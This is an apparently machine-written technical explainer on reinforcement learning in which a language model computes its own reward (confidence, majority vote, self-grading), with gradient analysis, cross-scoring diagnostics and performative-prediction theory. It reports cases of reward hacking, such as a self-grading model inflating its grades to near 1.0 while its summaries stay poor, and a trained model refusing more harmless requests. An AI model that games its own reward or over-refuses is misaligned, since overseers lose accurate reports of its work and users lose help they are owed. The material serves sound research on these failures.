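# Risks of training a model on signals it computes itself

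## What it means for a model to compute its own training signal

In each round of reinforcement learning, a language model writes answers, some procedure gives each answer a numerical reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-reward answers more likely. The reward usually comes from outside the model, for instance from a person, a second network or a program that checks the result. The model in training can also compute the reward itself, using its confidence in an answer, the agreement among several of its attempts, or a grade it gives its own work. Nobody then has to supply correct answers, but the same network produces both the answers and the rewards, so training can raise the rewards by changing either the answers or how the model grades them.

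In *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model from Alibaba, on 7,500 competition mathematics problems without using the correct answers. At each step, the model wrote seven solutions to each of 128 problems. The training program measured the model's confidence in each solution by calculating how strongly it had favoured some words over others while writing. It then compared the seven solutions to each problem and updated the model to make the more confident ones more probable and the less confident ones less probable. The updated model produced both the solutions and the confidence figures for the next batch. On 500 test problems, the share of correct answers rose from 54.4 to 61.2 per cent. The same training with correct answers as the reward reached 63.6 per cent.

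### From next-token probabilities to an update

A language model is a large function with adjustable numbers, its parameters, of which Qwen2.5-3B has about three billion. It reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and returns a probability for every token in its vocabulary that might come next. To write an answer, a program draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole answer is therefore a product. For a prompt x and an answer y of T tokens,

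π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × π(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁).

The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. Three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 make an answer with probability 0.36, and two hundred tokens at 0.95 each make one with probability about 0.000035. Because the product gets so small, most methods work with its logarithm, which turns the product into a sum.

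"Confidence" here can mean either the probability the model gave to the tokens it wrote or how it spread probability, at each position, over all the tokens it could have written. Entropy measures this spread as H = −Σ p(v) log p(v), summed over the vocabulary. With natural logarithms, four tokens at 0.25 each give an entropy of 1.39, one token at 0.97 and three at 0.01 each give 0.17, and one token with all the probability gives zero. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, a survey of training with less and less human feedback, caution that neither quantity is a probability of being correct unless it has been calibrated against whether answers are correct.

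In the language of reinforcement learning the model is a policy, that is, a probability distribution over answers to a prompt. The usual symbol is π_θ, where θ stands for the parameters. Whatever computes the reward r(x, y) is the measure. Training looks for parameters that make the expected reward as large as possible, and policy-gradient methods do this by sampling. The model writes an answer, and the algorithm works out the gradient, the direction in which a small change of the parameters would most increase the log-probability of that answer. It then moves the parameters along this direction in proportion to the answer's advantage A, which is its reward relative to some baseline. The update is thus an average of terms of the form

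A(x, y) ∇_θ log π_θ(y | x).

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and answers with a negative advantage less probable. The update is calculated the same way wherever the reward comes from, so a developer can add a self-computed reward to existing training code with little effort.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm in Zhao and colleagues' experiment, uses the model's other attempts at the same prompt as a baseline. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose the correct answer to a problem is 15, and four of the model's seven attempts end in 12, two in 15 and one in 18. A program that checks against the correct answer gives the two 15s a reward of 1 and the rest 0, so the 15s have an advantage of +1.58 and the others −0.63. If the reward is instead agreement with the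 most common answer, the four 12s have an advantage of +0.87 and the others −1.15, and this problem's contribution to the update pushes the model away from the correct answer. If the most common answer had been 15, the two rewards would have been identical. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) show in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* that, in general, the two updates differ only through problems on which the majority answer is wrong.

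Scoring within a group also means that if all seven answers earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the problem contributes nothing to the update, whether the answers are all right or all wrong.

Many recipes add a KL penalty, which discourages the policy from moving away from a reference policy, normally the model as it was before this training began. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two distributions P and Q is Σ P log(P/Q), which is zero when they are equal and grows as they become more different. Training then maximizes the expected reward minus β times the divergence between the current policy and the reference. A larger β keeps the model closer to the reference, as Lambert (2025) explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Zhao and colleagues set β to 0.005 for mathematics. According to *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking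 in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), the penalty is meant to prevent reward hacking, in which a model obtains high reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage, though some recent developers leave the penalty out. When the reward is the model's own confidence, the penalty restrains both the model's answers and the measure used to score them, because both are made of the same probabilities.

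### Where self-computed rewards come from

Some rewards need only the model's token probabilities. Self-certainty, the quantity in the opening case, is the average divergence of the model's next-token distributions from the uniform distribution, which gives every token the same probability. Other methods use low entropy or the probability of the whole answer. Only the prompts come from outside the model. All these methods assume that more confident answers are more likely to be correct, as *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) states. Where that holds, the reward takes little extra compute, since the model has already computed the probabilities, and it applies to an essay as easily as to an equation.

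A majority-vote reward measures agreement among a model's samples, giving 1 to answers that match the most common answer and 0 to the rest. The program reads only the final answers, so the model's probabilities affect the reward only through how often each answer appears. The prompts come from outside the model, as does the rule for extracting final answers and deciding when two are the same. In mathematics this rule is easy to write, because the model can put its result in a marked box. Many general tasks, as He and colleagues observe, have no suitable rule. Some variants instead group answers with similar meanings and reward those in a large group.

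A model can also produce a judgement in words. The developer gives it scoring instructions, and it scores one of its own answers or says which of two is better. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had a model score its answers out of five and trained it to favour the highest-scoring over the lowest-scoring. The scoring criteria in such methods come from outside the model. Yuan, Pang and colleagues also used some human-written examples of good answers, and human rankings that helped to select examples of good scoring. Yang and colleagues therefore treat such methods as borderline between human-grounded evaluation and rewards that don't rely on it.

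The remaining kind of reward starts from a known reference answer. The model writes its reasoning z, and the program computes the probability that the model then assigns to the reference answer y*. In *RLPR* (2025), the program replaces the model's own answer with the reference and averages the probabilities of the reference's tokens. Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, compared several versions and found that only the logarithm, log π_θ(y* | x, z), worked well for both short mathematical answers and long free-form ones. The raw probability of a long answer is so close to zero that the model learns nothing from it.

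The trained parameters compute this score, as they do for the other three sources. But someone outside has to supply a reference answer for every prompt, which makes this source by far the least independent of the four, and arguably too different to group with them. A model that raises this reward by giving the reference more probability has at least learned something about a correct answer, whereas a model that raises its self-certainty may have learned only to be more certain.

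### Labels, reward models and verifiers

With human labels, a person supplies a judgement or a correct answer for each training item. A reward model, a separate network that developers train on people's choices between pairs of answers, extends such judgements to answers that no person has seen. Its scores only approximate what people want, and the model trained on them (the policy) can learn to exploit the errors. In the standard procedure, however, developers freeze the reward model before they train the policy, so a given answer to a given prompt always receives the same score.

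A verifier is a check on answers that does not depend on the trained model. *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (2025) describes the usual verifier for mathematics, which extracts the final answer from the response, compares it with the reference and returns 1 or 0. For code, the verifier runs a test suite, and for formal mathematics it is a proof checker such as Lean. Tests may be incomplete, and a proof checker cannot confirm that a formal statement captures the intended theorem, but these faults do not come from the trained model. He et al. remark that a compiler is no weaker a check on a strong model than on a weak one.

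If a model's reward is a live measure, meaning one computed with the model's current parameters, the same answer can score differently at two training steps because the parameters have changed. A developer can instead choose a frozen measure, in which a fixed earlier copy of the model does the scoring, but that copy doesn't reflect anything the model has learned since the copy was made.

### Why developers want such signals

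The most immediate reason to have a model compute its own training signal is cost. Prompts are plentiful, but experts must write reference solutions in mathematics, and code needs thorough test suites and somewhere to run them. Automatic checking does not remove this expense because, as Yang and colleagues point out, every new task still needs its own answer, test or criterion. Much of what people ask of language models, such as creative writing, has several acceptable answers and no automatic check.

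The other reason is that people may eventually be unable to judge the work of very capable models. Long chains of reasoning already take a long time to read, and evaluators may need a model's help to find errors in work near the limit of expert ability. Zhao and colleagues give this as a motive for their method. Yuan and colleagues go further, arguing that human performance may cap a reward model trained on human preferences, and that a frozen reward model cannot improve as the policy does. They want the measure to change during training because they expect a better model to be a better judge.

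Training a model on signals it computes itself often works, at least for a while. Wilson and colleagues reviewed earlier experiments and ran their own, and they report that training without labels frequently recovers most of the improvement that correct answers would have given. In their survey, Yang and colleagues name two conditions for confidence rewards to work: the model must already give useful probability to good solutions, and its confidence must track correctness on the tasks in question. It is not unusual for a modern model to meet both conditions on school or competition mathematics. There is less reason to expect them to hold on unfamiliar material, where a substitute for labels is most needed.

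### What a rising reward can mean

Ordinary reinforcement learning treats the reward as a fixed part of the environment. Lambert's example is a thermostat that earns a point whenever the room is within two degrees of the target temperature. Its policy for switching the heater may change completely without altering that rule. With a live, self-computed reward the rule contains the parameters as well, and the quantity that training increases is

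J(θ) = E[ r_θ(x, y) ], with y drawn from π_θ(· | x).

Here θ appears in both the answers and the reward, so a rise in J may mean that the answers have improved, that the measure has changed, or both. With majority vote, for example, a model that always gives the same answer to a question gets an average reward of exactly 1 on that question, the highest possible, whether the answer is right or wrong. A climb from 0.55 to 0.95 could therefore mean that the model is settling on the right answer or on a mistake. *Co-RL* (2026) proposes training several models together because signals from the policy under training may reinforce that policy's existing biases and make its responses more alike.

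In experiments, training a model on a signal it computes itself has worked as well as training on correct answers for a time, but it has also raised the reward without improving the model's work. A 1.7-billion-parameter model that He and colleagues rewarded for matching the majority vote among its own answers at first kept pace with an identical model trained on correct answers. Later its reward kept rising while its accuracy on competition problems fell. The failure can be plainer when the model writes its own grades. Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, had an eight-billion-parameter model summarise news articles and used the grade it wrote for each summary as its reward. The reward approached its maximum of 1.0, while the quality of the summaries, scored by their overlap with reference summaries, stayed at about 0.05. When that overlap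 score was used as the reward instead, quality was about 0.20. The models were small and the quality score is crude, but neither limitation can explain a gap as wide as that between 1.0 and 0.05.

Rising confidence is not in itself a bad sign. In Zhao and colleagues' study, the model became both more confident and more accurate, and so did the comparison model, which learned from correct answers without any reward for confidence. A developer cannot distinguish this case from the summaries case by looking at the reward curve alone. If labels are expensive but obtainable, the developer can pay for a few hundred test problems with known answers and check the model's accuracy on them, but no such test set exists for tasks that nobody can judge.

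## How one training step changes both the answers and the measure

The parameters θ appear twice in the objective J(θ), and their two effects are easier to follow if each has its own letter. Let a stand for the parameters that produce the answers and m for the parameters that compute the reward. The average reward, or score, is then

R(a, m) = E[ r_m(x, y) ], with y drawn from π_a(· | x).

With a frozen reward model, the scoring parameters m stay fixed throughout training and only the answering parameters a change. When a model computes its own reward live, a = m = θ, so J(θ) = R(θ, θ). R is also defined when a and m differ. For example, a developer can use a saved copy of last week's model to score the answers today's model writes.

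### The two parts of the gradient

For one prompt, J is the sum over all possible answers of probability times reward, Σ π_θ(y | x) r_θ(x, y). The product rule of calculus splits its gradient into a sum in which the probabilities change and a sum in which the rewards change. Because ∇π = π ∇log π, both sums are averages over the model's own answers:

∇J(θ) = E[ r_θ(x, y) ∇ log π_θ(y | x) ] + E[ ∇ r_θ(x, y) ].

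The average on the left, the behaviour term, points towards parameters that make high-reward answers more probable, with each answer's reward held fixed. The average on the right, the measure term, points towards parameters that give more reward to the answers the model already writes. Schulman, Heess and colleagues (2015) derived the general rule for any calculation that mixes random draws with differentiable functions in *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs*. *Steering the Fidelity in State Preparation on Noisy Bosonic Systems* (2026) applies the rule to quantum systems.

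Most reinforcement learning code never calculates the measure term. Automatic differentiation follows every path from the parameters to the quantity being differentiated, unless the programmer marks part of the calculation as a constant, which is called stop-gradient. GRPO treats each answer's advantage as a constant, so the gradient passes only through log π and the update contains only the behaviour term.

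The measure changes anyway, because the update moves θ and the next batch of rewards comes from the new θ. Write B for the behaviour term, M for the measure term and η for the size of the step. A step with stop-gradient moves the parameters by ηB, and for small η the score rises by about

η (B·B + B·M).

B·B is the change in reward from the new answers, scored with the old measure. It is a sum of squares, so it is never negative. B·M is the change in reward for the old answers when the measure changes, and it can have either sign. It is positive if the parameter changes that favour high-reward answers also raise the scores the measure gives to the old answers. Stop-gradient leaves the effect on the measure out of the calculation of the step, but the step still changes the measure.

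The same kind of side effect made Zhao and colleagues' comparison model more confident, even though it learned only from correct answers. The shift did no visible harm there, since the model's correct answers on the 500 test problems still had significantly higher self-certainty than its incorrect ones. The gap was even clearer in the model trained on self-certainty itself.

### How the measure term depends on the reward

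If the reward is the log-probability of the whole answer, r = log π, the measure term is E[∇log π] = Σ π (∇π / π) = Σ ∇π. Probabilities add up to one, so their changes add up to zero, and the measure term averages to zero. For example, a model might give the two possible answers to a prompt probabilities p = 0.6 and 1 − p = 0.4. A small increase in p raises the log-probability of the first answer at a rate of 1/0.6 and lowers that of the second at a rate of 1/0.4. These rates cancel when weighted by the answers' probabilities. The behaviour term is log 0.6 − log 0.4 ≈ 0.405, so training raises p.

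Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, found that this cancellation had disabled a safeguard in published code. The simplest estimate of the KL penalty from one sampled answer is log π(y) − log π_ref(y). Some projects put this estimate into the loss and differentiated it. Because the reference policy does not depend on θ, the result is ∇log π, which averages to zero, so the penalty adds only noise. In a small simulated problem, the divergence drifted upwards despite this penalty. A more elaborate estimate, common in GRPO code, does restrain the policy when differentiated, but it penalises the divergence with the two distributions swapped. The swap made little difference for an 8-billion-parameter model that stayed near its reference, but it mattered when Tang and Munos trained a small model to imitate a much larger one and the two started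 far apart. A developer who relies on the KL penalty to restrain a live measure therefore has to check that the code calculates the penalty's behaviour term.

Self-certainty is different because it depends on the probabilities of all the tokens the model could have written at each position. If the two answers above are single tokens and make up the whole vocabulary, self-certainty is −½ log(2p) − ½ log(2(1 − p)), about 0.020 at p = 0.6, whichever token the model draws. In the terms of *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (2019), the behaviour term is the covariance between the reward and ∇log π, which is zero here because the reward is the same for both tokens. The measure term is 0.417, but the model would learn nothing from this prompt under GRPO.

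In longer answers, the early tokens determine which contexts the model reaches later, and the model may be more certain after one opening than after another. Rewards then differ between answers, which gives GRPO nonzero advantages to train on. The measure term generally remains too, but stop-gradient excludes it from the update.

In the two-token case, negative entropy and log π have the same average, p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p), so as rewards they define the same objective with the same total gradient, 0.405. That gradient is all behaviour term with log π, but all measure term with negative entropy, which is the same for both tokens. Stop-gradient therefore leaves the log π signal intact and deletes the negative entropy signal. Whether a rise in J counts as a change in the answers or in the measure thus depends partly on how the developer happened to write the reward.

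When the reward is based on a majority vote over a very large number of samples, a small change in the parameters almost never changes which answer is most common, so the measure term is zero until two answers tie. Past the tie, the reward of 1 moves from the old majority answer to the new one, and the old one gets 0.

A measure term can also be useful. When the reward is the log-probability of a known reference answer y* after the model's reasoning z, Kwiatkowski and colleagues give the gradient as

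E[ log π_θ(y* | x, z) ∇ log π_θ(z | x) + ∇ log π_θ(y* | x, z) ].

The right-hand part is the measure term. It does not cancel, because y* comes from the data rather than the model's distribution. It amounts to ordinary supervised training on the reference answer.

Researchers disagree about how much weight the measure term should have. *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* uses the raw probability of the reference answer as the reward, so this supervised term gets less weight when the reasoning makes that answer unlikely. With the logarithm, its weight is always 1. In the paper's example, full weight teaches a model to write the correct answer, 6 apples, after reasoning that leads to 7, which might weaken the link between reasoning and answer. Kwiatkowski and colleagues' experiments favoured the logarithm, but the model's reasoning became shorter early in training. On mathematics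 with short answers it grew back. On long free-form answers it stayed very short, and the model did about as well as one trained on the reference answers without any reasoning. In those runs the measure term apparently accounted for most of the improvement, which is acceptable if the developer wants good answers but less so if the aim was to train reasoning.

### A worked example with two answers

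The gradient describes very small steps. Over a longer stretch of training, the answers and the measure both change by amounts too large for the two terms at the starting point to describe. Suppose the reward is log π and training moves the policy from (0.6, 0.4) to (0.9, 0.1). The score was 0.6 log 0.6 + 0.4 log 0.4 = −0.673, and it is now 0.9 log 0.9 + 0.1 log 0.1 = −0.325, a rise of 0.348. Scoring each model's answers with each model gives four numbers:

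| | Scored by the old model | Scored by the new model |
|---|---|---|
| Old answers (0.6, 0.4) | −0.673 | −0.984 |
| New answers (0.9, 0.1) | −0.551 | −0.325 |

Training raised the score from −0.673 (top left of the table) to −0.325 (bottom right), a total of 0.348. How much of this rise is attributed to the answers and how much to the measure depends on which changes first. If the answers change first, the score rises by 0.122 to −0.551, and changing the measure then adds 0.226, so most of the rise seems to come from the measure. If the measure changes first, the score falls by 0.311 to −0.984, and changing the answers then adds 0.659, nearly twice the total rise.

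The order matters because the effect of a change in the answers depends on which measure is used to score them. Training moved 0.3 of the probability from the second answer to the first. Under the old measure, the two rewards differ by 0.405, so this shift raises the average reward by 0.3 × 0.405 = 0.122. Under the new measure, they differ by 2.197, so the same shift raises it by 0.659. The effect of changing the measure also depends on the mix of answers. The new model gives the first answer 0.405 more reward than the old one did and the second answer 1.386 less. This lowers the average reward when the second answer makes up 40 per cent of the sample, but raises it when that share is 10 per cent.

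For small steps, the two orders nearly agree. If p moves only from 0.60 to 0.61, the score rises by about 0.0043, and the measure's share is about +0.0002 in one order and −0.0002 in the other. If a developer split the whole run into such steps and added up the shares, the measure's total with log π as the reward would approach zero, since its term vanishes at every point along the way. The change in the answers would then account for the full 0.348. With negative entropy as the reward, the score rises by the same 0.348, but the change in the measure accounts for all of it in either order, because in the two-token case the reward does not depend on which token the model wrote.

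### Cross-scoring as a diagnostic

Cross-scoring fills in such a table for a real model. The developer keeps an earlier checkpoint, has the earlier and current models answer the same prompts, and has each model score both sets of answers. For confidence rewards, the developer runs the saved answers through each model and records the probabilities. For written grades, each model grades the same answers under the same instructions. Majority vote takes more work because the developer has to draw new samples from each model to find its most common answer.

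The top row of the table is often the most informative. The old answers have not changed, so any difference between the two columns comes from the measure. If a model that grades its own work used to give a set of summaries 0.6 on average and now gives the same summaries 0.8, its grading has become more generous, and that explains part of the rise in its reward during training without any improvement in the summaries. The left-hand column shows whether the new answers score higher than the old ones on the measure from before training.

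The top row is much less useful with log π. The new model's average log-probability for the old answers is lower than the old model's by exactly the KL divergence between the two policies. It therefore falls whenever the policy changes, so −0.984 doesn't show that the measure has become stricter. Likewise, in the bottom row, the new model always gives its own answers an average log-probability at least as high as the old model gives them.

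The four numbers in the table, and every way of dividing up the 0.348, are the same whichever answer is correct. But accuracy rose from 60 to 90 per cent if the first answer is right, and fell from 40 to 10 per cent if it is wrong. Cross-scoring can therefore show that a measure has drifted, but not whether the answers have improved. Even a good score from the old model shows only that the new answers are of a kind the old model already preferred.

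### Optimizing confidence directly

A developer can also train on the measure term deliberately. Zhao and colleagues tried this by using negative self-certainty as a loss and differentiating it. Sampling a token is not differentiable, so the gradient of this loss on answers already written is the measure term alone. Self-certainty rose quickly, and accuracy rose at first too, but then the model collapsed. Their usual GRPO training, with self-certainty as the reward, stayed stable and ended with higher accuracy. Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference to GRPO's use of self-certainty only as a relative weight among answers to the same problem.

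The formula for self-certainty shows how direct optimization can go wrong. It averages the negative logarithm of the probability of every token in the vocabulary, equally weighted, and has no upper limit. Suppose one token has nearly all the probability at some position and each of 150,000 others has one in a billion. If training makes each of those others a thousand times less likely, self-certainty rises by about 6.9, but the model's text is practically unchanged. GRPO doesn't directly reward such a change. It can only make some of the sampled answers more likely relative to others, and it subtracts the group's mean, which cancels any increase shared equally by all seven answers.

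Experiments with entropy, a different confidence measure, gave similar results. In *One-shot Entropy Minimization*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by directly differentiating its entropy at each token it wrote, using a single unlabelled problem about wind pressure on a sail. After ten steps, accuracy on a set of 500 competition problems had risen from 53.0 to 78.8 per cent. Past about step ten, the entropy loss kept falling while the average score on four reasoning benchmarks declined. Runs that differed only in random seed could differ in average score by up to a factor of two, so Gao and colleagues based this trend on sixteen runs. Qwen models may have seen benchmark problems during pretraining, but that cannot explain the whole gain, because the later *One-shot Entropy Minimization for Language Model Reasoning* also found substantial gains in a 7-billion-parameter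 model pretrained from scratch on data cleaned of test problems.

The evidence does not support treating the measure term as the harmful part and stop-gradient as the cure. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning* (Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used entropy both as a loss on the model's own outputs and as a reinforcement learning reward. With the reward version, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model matched or outperformed models trained by reinforcement learning on 60,000 labelled examples. But other models trained with GRPO failed through the behaviour term. When Zhao and colleagues used negative entropy as the reward, a 1.5-billion-parameter model ended up writing the same character whatever the prompt, and a 3-billion-parameter model reached a good peak and then steadily declined. When the reward was raw log π, whose measure term averages to zero in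 any case, the 3-billion-parameter model's answers rapidly became shorter and less accurate, because every extra token lowers the probability of the whole answer.

The comparison between direct optimization and GRPO also doesn't isolate the effect of the measure term. GRPO omits that term, but it also compares answers within a group, rescales the differences and limits the size of each change. Any of these could account for some of the stability. The experiment does establish that a developer who differentiates a confidence measure directly can raise it quickly and should expect the early gains in accuracy to run out.

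### Changing one side at a time

When the measure is itself a piece of text, a developer can choose which side to train. Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Self-CTRL*, asked a model how it handles a class of requests, for example requests that involve discrimination, and separately gave it a request from that class. A scoring procedure then judged whether the stated rule fitted the response. The rule serves as the standard for the response, much as a measure does, but the model writes both. If e is the explanation, x′ the question that prompts it and φ the consistency score, the gradient of the average score is

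E[ φ(e, y) ( ∇ log π_θ(y | x) + ∇ log π_θ(e | x′) ) ].

Training on the whole expression lets the response move towards the rule and the rule move towards the response. Pres and colleagues also trained on each part alone. Behaviour training keeps only ∇log π(y | x). It compares several responses against one reference explanation and reinforces those that fit. Explanation training compares several explanations against one reference response instead.

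In one of their examples, a user wants help screening applicants' personal statements for "cultural fit", with attention to minority candidates. The untrained model's rule prohibited promoting discrimination, yet the model offered to do the analysis, so the consistency score was 0. After behaviour training, the model refused and the score rose to 1. After explanation training, the score was also 1, but the model still went along with the request, and its rule now prohibited only things like instructions for making explosives. Consistency rose equally in both cases, but only behaviour training improved the model's conduct. Explanation training weakened the rule, though this at least made it a more honest account of what the model does, which was the purpose of that training.

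In tests on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with 756 training requests, each method generally improved the side it trained. Behaviour training cut the success rate of attacks in HarmBench, a test of harmful requests, from 15 to 0.5 per cent, but raised refusals of harmless requests from 1 to about 10 per cent. Explanation training made the model's stated rules far more useful for predicting its refusals. When another model used these rules to write requests that should be refused under them, the trained model refused 92 per cent, up from 36. In a separate test, a model learned to simulate biased coins and then trained its explanations to fit its own coin flips. Its stated biases came close to the true ones, even for ten coins that were left out of the explanation training and whose true biases it never saw.

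Leaving one side out of the gradient does not keep it fixed, because both sides use the same parameters. For the same reason, stop-gradient does not freeze a measure. Pres and colleagues therefore sampled text from the original model before training, for the side that was meant to stay fixed, and penalized the model during training for making that text less probable. This limits drift but does not rule it out. Explanation training still lowered the success rate of HarmBench attacks somewhat, although no response was ever rewarded.

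Consistency can also mean little, since a model that says it refuses everything, and does, is perfectly consistent. In early runs the explanations tended to converge on "be safe" for every kind of request, a rule that almost any response can be said to follow. Pres and colleagues countered this by asking for concrete criteria, averaging the verdicts of eight judges with conflicting ethical outlooks, and, when training behaviour, adding a reward for engaging with requests that the stated rule allowed. The original model, with its trained additions switched off, acted as the judge for that reward, so the standard stayed the same while the trained model's answers changed.

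## What performative prediction says about the loop

A bank trains a model on past loans to predict which applicants will default, and it charges higher interest to those with a high predicted risk. The higher rate makes their loans harder to repay, so some default partly because of the prediction. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) calls a prediction performative when acting on it changes the outcome. When the bank retrains on the new loans, it fits data that its last model helped to produce, and the new model changes the data again.

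Training on a self-computed reward is circular in the same way, because each update changes the scores that the next update uses. The theory of performative prediction defines the stable points of such a loop and gives conditions under which it converges to one.

### Stable models and optimal models

Let θ be the bank's model, and let D(θ) be the distribution of applicants and repayments that the bank observes once it uses θ. The function D is the distribution map. If ℓ(z; θ) is the model's loss on one data point z, its performative risk is

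PR(θ) = E[ ℓ(z; θ) ], with z drawn from D(θ).

In ordinary machine learning, the model's parameters θ appear only in the loss, because the data do not depend on the model. A model's performative risk is its loss on the data that result from deploying it, and a model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. A model is performatively stable if no other model would have a lower loss on the data that result from deploying the stable model. A bank that retrains a stable model on those data gets the same model back.

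Perdomo and colleagues show the difference between stable and optimal models with a biased coin. A feature X is either +1 or −1, and a model forecasts heads with probability ½ + θX. The true probability is ½ + μX + εθX, where ε sets how strongly the forecast shifts the coin's bias. Suppose μ and ε are both 0.2. The stable model is θ = μ/(1 − ε) = 0.25. When X is +1, it forecasts heads with probability 0.75, which is also the true probability given that forecast. The optimal model is θ = μ/(1 − 2ε) = 0.33. It forecasts 0.83 when the true probability is 0.77, yet its average squared error is 0.183, against 0.188 for the stable model, because its exaggerated forecasts push the coin further from even odds and make the outcome easier to predict.

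A stable model can also be optimal. In *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction*, Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues (2020) describe a forecast of travel time on a route that drivers avoid when the forecast is long. Suppose rain would add 12 minutes in normal traffic, and each extra minute in the forecast takes 0.2 minutes off the real delay. A model that forecasts 10 extra minutes is then exactly right, because its forecast reduces the delay from 12 minutes to 10. The model is stable, and it is also optimal because it has no error left to remove.

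In general, neither stability nor optimality implies the other, and stability is much easier to check. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey of the field, *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, that stability is a property of a single model, so one can check it by retraining the model on the data it brings about and seeing whether it changes. Certifying that a model is optimal would require comparing it with every alternative, each on the data that alternative would bring about.

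### When retraining converges

In repeated retraining, the next model θ_{t+1} is the one with the lowest loss on D(θ_t), the data that the current model brings about. In the coin example, starting at θ = 0 gives 0.2, then 0.24, then 0.248. Each round reduces the distance to the stable value of 0.25 to a fifth of what it was.

Perdomo and colleagues prove convergence from three properties of the problem:

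- Sensitivity, ε, limits how far the data move when the model changes. The distance between D(θ) and D(θ′) is at most ε times the distance between θ and θ′. The distance between distributions is the earth mover's distance, the least average distance that probability must travel to turn one distribution into the other.
- Smoothness, β, limits how quickly the gradient of the loss changes when either the parameters or the data change.
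- Strong convexity, γ, is a minimum amount of upward curvature. The loss has a single lowest point, and its gradient grows by at least γ for each unit of distance from that point.

If two models are a distance d apart, their data differ by at most εd, so the gradients of the average loss differ by at most βεd. If the loss has curvature of at least γ, this moves its minimum by at most βεd/γ, which is therefore the most the two models can differ after one round of retraining. When ε is less than γ/β, the distance shrinks every round, and retraining converges to a single stable model from any start. If the loss also changes at a rate of at most L as the data change, every stable model lies within 2Lε/γ of every optimal one.

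Retraining can fail to converge without these assumptions. Suppose the outcome is 0 whenever the forecast is at least ½ and 1 whenever it is lower. Retraining then alternates between forecasts of 1 and 0 forever, and no stable model exists. Without strong convexity, retraining can fail even when the data barely respond to the model. Suppose the loss is proportional to yθ, with θ between −1 and 1 and the outcome y equal to εθ. Retraining from any positive θ gives −1, and retraining from any negative θ gives 1. The stable model is θ = 0, but retraining from anywhere else alternates between −1 and 1, however small ε is. Smaller steps do not help, since Mendler-Dünner and colleagues proved that γ/β is also a sharp threshold for gradient descent.

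### When the reward depends on the policy

*Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022) extends these ideas to policies. In its framework, deploying a policy π can change both the rewards and the transition probabilities between states. V(π′; π) is the value of policy π′ in the environment that results from deploying π. A policy π is stable if no policy π′ has a higher value than π in that environment, so π′ = π maximizes V(π′; π). An optimal policy maximizes V(π; π).

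Their example has one state and two actions. If the policy picks action a with probability θ, the reward is ½ − εθ for a and ½ + εθ for b. Let ε be 0.2. A policy that picks a with probability ¼ gets 0.45 from a and 0.55 from b, for an average of 0.525, the highest possible. Retraining on these rewards moves the policy to b alone because b's reward is higher, but both rewards then become 0.5. The new policy is stable but has a lower average reward. Retraining treats the rewards as fixed, although b's was higher only because the policy sometimes picked a.

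Expected reward is linear in how often the policy takes each action in each state, so plain reinforcement learning lacks the curvature that the convergence proof requires. Mandal and colleagues add curvature with a quadratic penalty on those frequencies. Retraining then converges if the penalty is strong enough relative to the sensitivity of the rewards and transitions to the policy. Their sufficient condition requires a strength inversely proportional to the fourth power of one minus the discount factor. The discount factor is the weight on each step relative to the one before, and a value of 0.9 multiplies the required strength by 10,000.

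Retraining can find only stable policies. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Huang, 2025) gave the first polynomial-time method for finding optimal ones. The method tries slightly different policies, measures each one's value in the environment it produces, and estimates the gradient of V(π; π) from the differences, so the estimate includes the policy's effect on its own rewards. This guarantee, too, holds only when the regularization outweighs the environment's response.

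### Self-reward as a performative problem

A language model with a live measure fits this framework well. The prompt is the state, the answer is the action, and the reward r_θ depends on the policy. The transitions do not depend on the policy. If each token counts as an action, the next state is the text so far plus that token. The value V(π′; π) becomes the score R(a, m), where a and m are the parameters of π′ and π.

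Suppose a developer trains each new model fully against the scores computed by the previous one, so that a_{t+1} maximizes R(a, a_t). A model is performatively stable if this retraining returns the same model. It is performatively optimal if it maximizes J(a) = R(a, a). An update with stop-gradient is a small step of this retraining, because it follows only the behaviour term. It can stop once no small change in the answers alone would raise the score. An update that also includes the measure term follows the full gradient of J.

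### The log-probability reward with a KL penalty

One self-computed reward is simple enough to solve completely. Let the reward be log π, and let the developer subtract k times the KL divergence from a fixed reference policy π_ref. (The coefficient is often written β, but β already stands for smoothness in this theory.) In each round, training finds the policy π that maximizes

E[ log π_old(y) ] − k · KL(π ‖ π_ref), with y drawn from π.

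*Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) includes a short proof of the standard solution for any reward r. The objective equals a constant minus k times the KL divergence between π and the distribution proportional to π_ref · exp(r/k). That divergence is zero only when the two are the same, so the best policy is that distribution. Putting log π_old in place of r gives

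π_new ∝ π_ref · π_old^(1/k).

With two answers, the update is simple to write in log-odds, the logarithm of the first answer's probability divided by the second's. The new log-odds equal the reference's log-odds plus 1/k times the old log-odds. If the reference is (0.6, 0.4), with log-odds of 0.405, and training starts from it with k = 2, the first answer's probability rises from 0.60 to 0.65, then 0.67, then 0.68, and approaches 0.69.

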